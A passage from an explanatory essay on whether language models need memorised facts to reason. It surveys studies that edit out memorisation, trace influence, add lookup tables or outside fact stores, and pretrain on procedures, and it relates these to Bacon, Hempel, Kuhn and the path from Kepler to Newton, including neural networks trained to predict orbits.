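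2. They used these records to split each grid into components, and estimated how sharply the model's average error would rise if a component changed. A component that many passages use scores high. One that matters to only a few passages scores low, because changing it makes no difference to the rest.
3. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the highest-scoring components, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total score, and removed the others.

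The model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit, and 3.4 per cent afterwards. The table shows how much of its original performance it kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
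| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could therefore lose almost all its ability to recite and still reason logically, as Karpathy would hope. But it kept most of its facts, and the edit mainly damaged rare ones. Its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell 78 per cent from its original level, while its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. Everyday reasoning probably relies most on common facts, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could reason without them.

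The scores for logic may also overstate the model's reasoning ability. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit corrected its answer. The model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. The original model answered True and the edited one answered False, but both had wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. The edited model then joined this result to False with "and", which gives False whatever the first part is.

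A test on images supports Karpathy's worry about memory more clearly. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, 10 per cent of which had random labels. Their edit reduced the share of mislabelled photographs given the memorised label from 82 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. However, the classifier had memorised false labels, like the wrong sums that Du and colleagues taught their network. Correct facts need not do the same harm, and the edited language model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

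Both models had learned from the full training data before the edit, so the experiment can test whether a model still needs what it memorised, but not whether it could have learned to reason without memorising it.

### Whether arithmetic rests on stored sums

The edit impaired arithmetic more than recall of facts. One problem asked for the total number of sheep if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

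The damage to arithmetic is weak evidence that the model had memorised sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that the model might instead have calculated them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Their edit removes rarely used components, so it would damage both stored sums and such machinery. Calculation is possible, since the network that learned addition modulo 113 ended up calculating its sums instead of storing them. Merullo and colleagues also cite one study in which language models add by trigonometry and another in which they rely on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules.

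An earlier study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), looked for the source of such answers in the training text. It tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then estimated how the probability of each model's answer would change if each of 5 million training documents had counted for slightly more or less. Estimating this effect, called influence, avoids retraining the model without each document in turn.

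For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions, but for only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The influential documents for mathematics more often showed a method. Text or code explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues found no such pattern for most factual questions.

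This is good evidence that models learn methods from worked examples instead of looking up whole solutions. It fits the idea that the particular numbers in those examples served only to teach the method. But it doesn't rule out that a model recalls memorised sums within a solution, because so many documents imply that 7 − 4 = 3 that no single one need have much influence. A model could follow a general method for slopes and recall the small subtractions, much as a pupil does.

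Ruis and colleagues also considered the opposite explanation, that the models might have depended on rare documents outside the sampled part of the pretraining text. They thought this unlikely because the influential documents they found were plainly relevant, and because the sample contained the answers to many of the steps but those answers were not influential.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) later extended the method to fine-tuning. It found that difficult examples in both mathematics and programming most influenced mathematical reasoning, whereas easy programming tasks most influenced reasoning about code. Neither study can show whether a model could have learned the methods from text without facts. It is also unclear how separate the two kinds of learning are. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026),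 memorisation and generalisation emerged at about the same time in early pretraining, and each seemed to depend on the other.

### Adding a memory inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model reasoned better when given more memory, which is evidence against the idea that memory distracts a model. The added memory, called Engram, is a large table built into the model. The model uses the last two or three tokens to look up an entry in the table, then uses the context to set how much weight the entry gets.

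Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one model, they moved 5.7 billion parameters from the part that computes to the table. This model scored 50.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and the other scored 48.8. The gain was larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model with the table scored 55.9 per cent and the other scored 50.9.

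The proposed explanation for how a lookup table helps the Engram model reason resembles the argument from chunks in human memory. An ordinary model may need about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular person. A model that can look the phrase up has more layers left for the rest of the problem. Consistent with this, activity in Engram's fifth layer most resembled activity in about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model it was compared with. The table stores something closer to familiar phrases than to complete facts, but this still counts against the view that a model reasons better the less it remembers.

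When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA and at most 44 per cent on other factual tests. It kept between 81 and 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the facts. They did not draw conclusions about reasoning from this test. The model had learned to work with the table, so removing it suddenly could cause errors unrelated to missing facts.

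### Keeping facts in an outside store

Researchers can avoid that problem by training a model from the start to fetch facts from a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this with Wikipedia text in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. If a sentence said that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, for example, they stored that fact in the database and inserted a request for it just before the name "Ajaccio". During training, the model had to predict the request and the rest of the sentence, but its errors on "Ajaccio" did not count, so training did little to make it memorise the name.

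The new model, with 382 million parameters, wrote biographies in which 31.9 per cent of the statements were correct, compared with 14.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0 per cent for Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. The new model did as well as the ordinary one on five tests of language understanding.

*Co-LMLM* (Yair Feldman, Linxi Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the requests more flexible by having the model search the store with its internal activity instead of writing a query. The table gives scores out of 100 for models with 360 million parameters, trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. The store held facts from Wikipedia.

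| Test | Ordinary model | Model with store | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (includes obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult facts) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |

On SimpleQA Verified, this small model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger system from 2025. Without the store, it did worse than the ordinary model on all three tests, though only slightly worse on PopQA, so it had kept fewer facts in its parameters. Its language understanding was again about the same.

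A model can therefore learn to understand ordinary text without memorising many of the facts in it. But it still reads those facts during training, and once "Ajaccio" is in the sentence, the model can use it to predict the words that follow. The experiments show only that the model can work with fewer stored facts. They don't test whether it could learn without reading those facts. They also provide little evidence about harder reasoning, because the models were small and Zhao and colleagues treated questions that require several linked facts as outside the scope of their system.

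The model also has to look facts up when it needs them. Yair Feldman and colleagues improved its scores by up to 9.3 points by forcing it to search before answering. Most of its errors on PopQA came from fetching the wrong fact. People who know too little about a subject have similar difficulties when they look facts up.

Stored facts can also help a model find other facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined the reasoning Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote when answering factual questions. The model often recalled related facts. When the researchers gave it these facts in place of its full reasoning, it did considerably better than with meaningless filler. A model without stored facts would have to look up these related facts as well as the answer.

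An outside store is easier to justify for rare facts. *KARLA* (2026), which describes another model that queries a database, cites an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, Karpathy's billion-parameter core could hold at most about 250 megabytes of facts, and storing that much would leave no room for procedures.

But a model can look up methods as well as facts, so it need not store every method itself. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a collection of 32 million short methods, each paired with the kind of subproblem it solves. A model writes out the subproblem it is working on, retrieves suitable methods and continues, which improved its reasoning.

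### Learning procedures before facts

A stricter test of whether learning procedures requires facts is to withhold the facts at first. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences of symbols that stated no facts about the world. The tasks included sorting a list, removing repeated items, and continuing a string of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match its opening one.

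Training small models on brackets raised their accuracy at finding one item among thirty pairs from 10 to 98 per cent. This may be because, to close a bracket correctly, a model has to look back for its partner.

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models briefly on symbols before training them on ordinary material. A model that first trained on 2.1 million tokens of symbols needed only 55 per cent of the usual web text, about 295 million fewer tokens, to predict new text equally well. Models needed 67 per cent of the usual computer code and 86 per cent of the usual mathematics problems. The benefit also appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

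The models' advantage came from more than extra training. In the tests with small models, shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed it. Before moving to ordinary text, Jiang and colleagues also reset the numbers that represented each symbol, so the models could not carry over what they had learned about particular symbols. The models must have kept something more general, such as ways of comparing or copying items.

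This is good evidence against the strict claim that facts must come first, because the models learned useful procedures before they were trained on any facts about the world. Jiang and colleagues call these procedures "scaffolding", which reverses the slogan about rote learning. But the procedures were simple, and the models still needed a lot of ordinary text afterwards. That text contained both facts and examples of reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a model could learn to reason about the world from the examples alone.

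## Whether many recorded observations lead to a theory

The *-ed* rule and the method for addition modulo 113 are patterns, not theories. A learner might get from facts to patterns through practice and comparison but still need something else to reach a theory that explains those patterns. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about this step, though they mostly discuss scientists discovering theories rather than pupils learning them.

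### Bacon's tables of heat

In *Novum Organum* (1620), Francis Bacon complained that philosophers jumped from a few observations to the most general principles. He wanted them to rise by degrees, from observations to modest generalisations, which he called axioms, then to broader ones, and to the most general only at the end. His main example was an investigation of heat:

1. List cases where heat is present, such as sunlight, flames and boiling liquids.
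2. List similar cases where it is absent, such as moonlight.
3. List cases where it varies, such as animals, which get hotter with exercise.
4. Reject any property that does not come and go with heat. Light fails this test, because moonlight isn't hot and boiling water doesn't glow.
5. Propose an explanation that fits all the cases.

Bacon proposed that heat is a rapid motion of the small parts of a body, which is close to the modern view. His tables of observations had only ruled out other explanations, so he had to supply this one himself. He acknowledged that he was allowing himself to propose it before he had finished ruling out the alternatives.

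His method is a version of the order claim, but it doesn't support rote learning or even the storage claim. He thought there were too many instances to handle from memory, and insisted on written tables.

### Which facts to collect

Carl Hempel argued in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) that scientists cannot begin by collecting facts without a hypothesis. A scientist who tried to collect all the facts would have to record the shape of every grain of sand, and would never finish. Collecting only the relevant facts also requires a hypothesis, because a question alone does not determine which facts are relevant.

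Hempel's example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital. From 1844 to 1846, childbed fever killed between 6.8 and 11.4 per cent of the mothers in his maternity division each year, but less than 3 per cent of those in the division next door. Semmelweis could see from these figures that there was a problem, but not what to record next. He tested one guess after another. He had women give birth lying on their sides, as they did next door, and he asked a priest to stop ringing a bell on his way past the beds, in case it frightened them. Neither change helped.

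In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died of an illness similar to the mothers' after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis now suspected that doctors and students were carrying material from corpses to the mothers. Where their hands had been became relevant only after he suspected this. He made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 the death rate fell to 1.27 per cent.

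Hempel also denied that any mechanical procedure could turn data into theories, because theories often use terms that don't appear in the data. For example, a chemist can record weights and volumes without using the term "atom".

Karl Popper used to tell physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He concluded in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that people always observe with some problem or expectation in mind. Earlier observations may have shaped that expectation, he argued, but those observations depended on still earlier expectations, and the first ones are inborn, such as a baby's expectation of being fed. Learning theory supports him to the extent that a learner with no starting assumptions can't generalise.

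These are strong objections to Bacon's method as an account of discovery, but weaker objections to the advice that pupils should memorise facts before learning theories. A pupil who learns the dates of the First World War doesn't have to work out which dates matter, because a historian with some theory of the war has already chosen them. Popper's point still applies to what the pupil notices in the facts she has learned.

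A test of AI agents suggests that having someone else choose the observations can help. *SciGame* (2026) asked agents to discover scientific laws, some of which the researchers had altered. With only eight observations, three models succeeded on altered laws 47 to 65 per cent of the time when the observations were preset, and 28 to 35 per cent of the time when they chose their own. Choosing was an advantage only when the agents could make more observations.

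### Learning a theory from standard problems

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, wrote about how students learn an existing theory. In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he noted that physics students often say they have understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end of it. He thought students learn what the theory means by solving those problems.

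Newton's second law, for example, states that force equals mass times acceleration. For a falling stone this becomes

mg = m × d²s/dt²,

where m is the stone's mass, g the strength of gravity and s the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml × d²θ/dt².

A student who has memorised "force equals mass times acceleration" can't apply it to a new situation just by substituting numbers. He also has to learn to pick out the forces and accelerations. Kuhn thought that students do this by seeing a new problem as like one they have already solved, and that scientists do the same. Galileo saw a swinging pendulum as like a ball that rolls down one slope and up another. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many tiny ones joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum.

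Kuhn's account supports the storage claim, but learners must store solved problems rather than isolated facts. It also counts against the removal claim, because physicists keep using old problems as models for new ones. It gives the order claim only limited support, because students understand a law only after working through cases but have usually read the law first. None of this is rote learning, since reciting a solution would not help with the next problem. Kuhn relied on history and students' reports rather than experiments, though his view fits the finding that students learned more from a lecture after analysing cases.

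### From Tycho's records to Newton's law

The law of gravitation is one of the best examples of a theory that followed a long accumulation of data. Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman, recorded the positions of the planets for more than twenty years. His better measurements were accurate to about two arcminutes, which is about a fifteenth of the width of the full moon.

Johannes Kepler joined Tycho in 1600 and worked on the orbit of Mars. After some seventy rounds of calculation, he had a circular orbit that gave the planet's direction from the Sun to within about two arcminutes at the times he checked. But it put Mars at the wrong distance from the Sun. When he adjusted the circle to correct the distances, some of the directions were wrong by eight arcminutes.

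Kepler rejected a circular orbit for Mars because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by up to eight arcminutes. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of only about ten arcminutes, so with older records Kepler would have had no reason to worry about an error of eight. Kepler wrote that these eight minutes alone had shown the way to a reform of all astronomy. He tried an egg-shaped orbit, and in 1605 settled on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The ellipse is less than half a per cent narrower than it is long, so telling it from a circle took very accurate records.

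Kepler needed more than the records to arrive at the ellipse. Tycho had the same records and believed that the Sun moves round the Earth, carrying the other planets with it. His arrangement and Copernicus's gave the same directions to the planets, so astronomers could not use those directions to choose between them. Kepler also had the idea that a force from the Sun pushes the planets round. He was wrong about how this force worked, but the idea led him to look for an orbit that such a force could explain.

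In 1619 Kepler published another pattern. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and r is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, then T² = r³. For Jupiter, r is 5.20 and T is 11.86, so both sides come to about 141. Kepler's laws predict where planets will be, but they don't explain why planets move that way or describe how an apple falls.

Isaac Newton's theory does both. The simplest case is a circular orbit, where a planet's acceleration towards the Sun is

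a = 4π²r / T².

Replacing T² with r³ gives

a = 4π² / r².

Kepler's pattern implies that a planet twice as far from the Sun accelerates a quarter as much, which a force that weakens with the square of the distance would explain. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton proved the corresponding result for ellipses. He also applied the law to the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree is. The Moon's acceleration should therefore be 1/3,600 of the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure.

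Newton's law also implies that Kepler's laws are not exactly true. The planets attract one another, so Jupiter and Saturn pull each other slightly off their ellipses. Pierre Duhem and later Popper argued from this that Newton had not just generalised from Kepler's laws, since nobody can arrive at a theory just by generalising from statements it contradicts.

Tycho's records therefore let Kepler reject wrong orbits and check the right one. They could not supply the idea of a universal force, because they listed only positions. The case supports the view that this theory required many accurate facts first, but not that anyone had to memorise them, because Kepler worked from Tycho's written records. Newton's derivation started from Kepler's patterns, so it did not need the individual positions, although astronomers still needed observations to test the theory.

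### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would make the same transition from Kepler to Newton. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, using 20 billion tokens of data from 10 million solar systems. The network predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its R², which measures how well predictions match the true values, was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

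The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to do this. They supplied 1 per cent of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the two bodies, and three of the five left out distance. The search program was not the problem, because the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when another learner was given the true masses, velocities and positions.

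Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network can predict well without learning the underlying theory. They trained networks on lists of moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had kept the information needed to predict legal moves, which doesn't require the whole board.

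### Which assumptions lead to forces

The failure may have had as much to do with how the data was presented to the network as with learning from data in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, nothing in the tokens indicated which bins were close together. Even after training, the network's internal representation of the bins matched their true positions only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, so a network can't work out the force without representing how far a planet is from the Sun.

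Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up when a network predicted many steps ahead, and the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks better at handling their own errors. With these two changes, the networks predicted well but still represented ellipses more accurately than forces.

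A third change produced forces. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on where it is and how it is moving. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the network to the two most recent positions, so that it could not trace the orbit and continue the curve. The table shows how accurately (R²) a simple formula could calculate forces and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity.

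| Positions the network could see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network resembled Kepler when it saw many past positions and Newton when it saw only a few. The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's pattern over Newton's theory.

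This is good evidence that built-in assumptions affect what a network learns from the same kind of data. But Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they already knew Newton's mechanics, and they needed that knowledge to look for forces in the network. The network did not write down a law. They also used a single planet and the same strength of gravity throughout, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses in their simulations. Finding forces inside a network also doesn't show that it can use them in a new task.

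Other researchers have recovered the law itself by building more assumptions into the model. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on thirty years of real movements of the Sun, planets and moons, then used a search for formulas to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They had built Newton's laws of motion into the network from the start, so it only had to learn the force.

One response is that these systems have a partial understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) counts a system as understanding something when its internal model captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. By that standard, neural networks often understand a good deal, but their knowledge tends to consist of separate pieces that each work locally rather than a few general principles. The five force formulas fit this description well. In the terms used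 for pupils, such a network has learned patterns but not a theory.

### Models trained only on old texts

Some discoveries began with very little data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives the example of general relativity, arguing that Einstein had too few relevant observations to generalise from and needed abduction, meaning the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy thinks that language models can generalise from data and derive consequences from assumptions, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

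*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument about Max Planck, who proposed that matter exchanges energy in separate amounts of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical mechanics did not allow for this assumption, so a learner that only chooses among existing kinds of explanation, like the learner who considers only wirings of a lamp, could not have found it from any number of observations.

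It is difficult to test whether observations lead an ordinary language model to a theory, because its training data already describes the discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when the episodes had their real names, but only 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers had renamed everything. Even with the new names, it was right about relativity every time, probably because it recognised the formula.

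Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a cleaner test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. Several groups have begun to build models of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text contained no computer programs, but the model could write some very simple ones after being shown a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

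Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard because old books may have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring how poorly a model predicts descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Predictions should get worse for events after the date when the training text ends, and in the models tested they began to get worse around that date.

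Attempts at actual discoveries have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an Einstein-style breakthrough?"), describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it results that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop the idea. Most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without explaining the results.

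These failures are weak evidence for Zahavy's claim, because the models are small and their training text is poor. Levine and colleagues found that training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

Mathematics also provides evidence against the claim. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study with Vafa, called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. He added that the system, unlike Einstein, had combined ideas already in the literature. But using existing ideas does not by itself make a discovery less original, since Kepler took the ellipse from Greek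 geometry.
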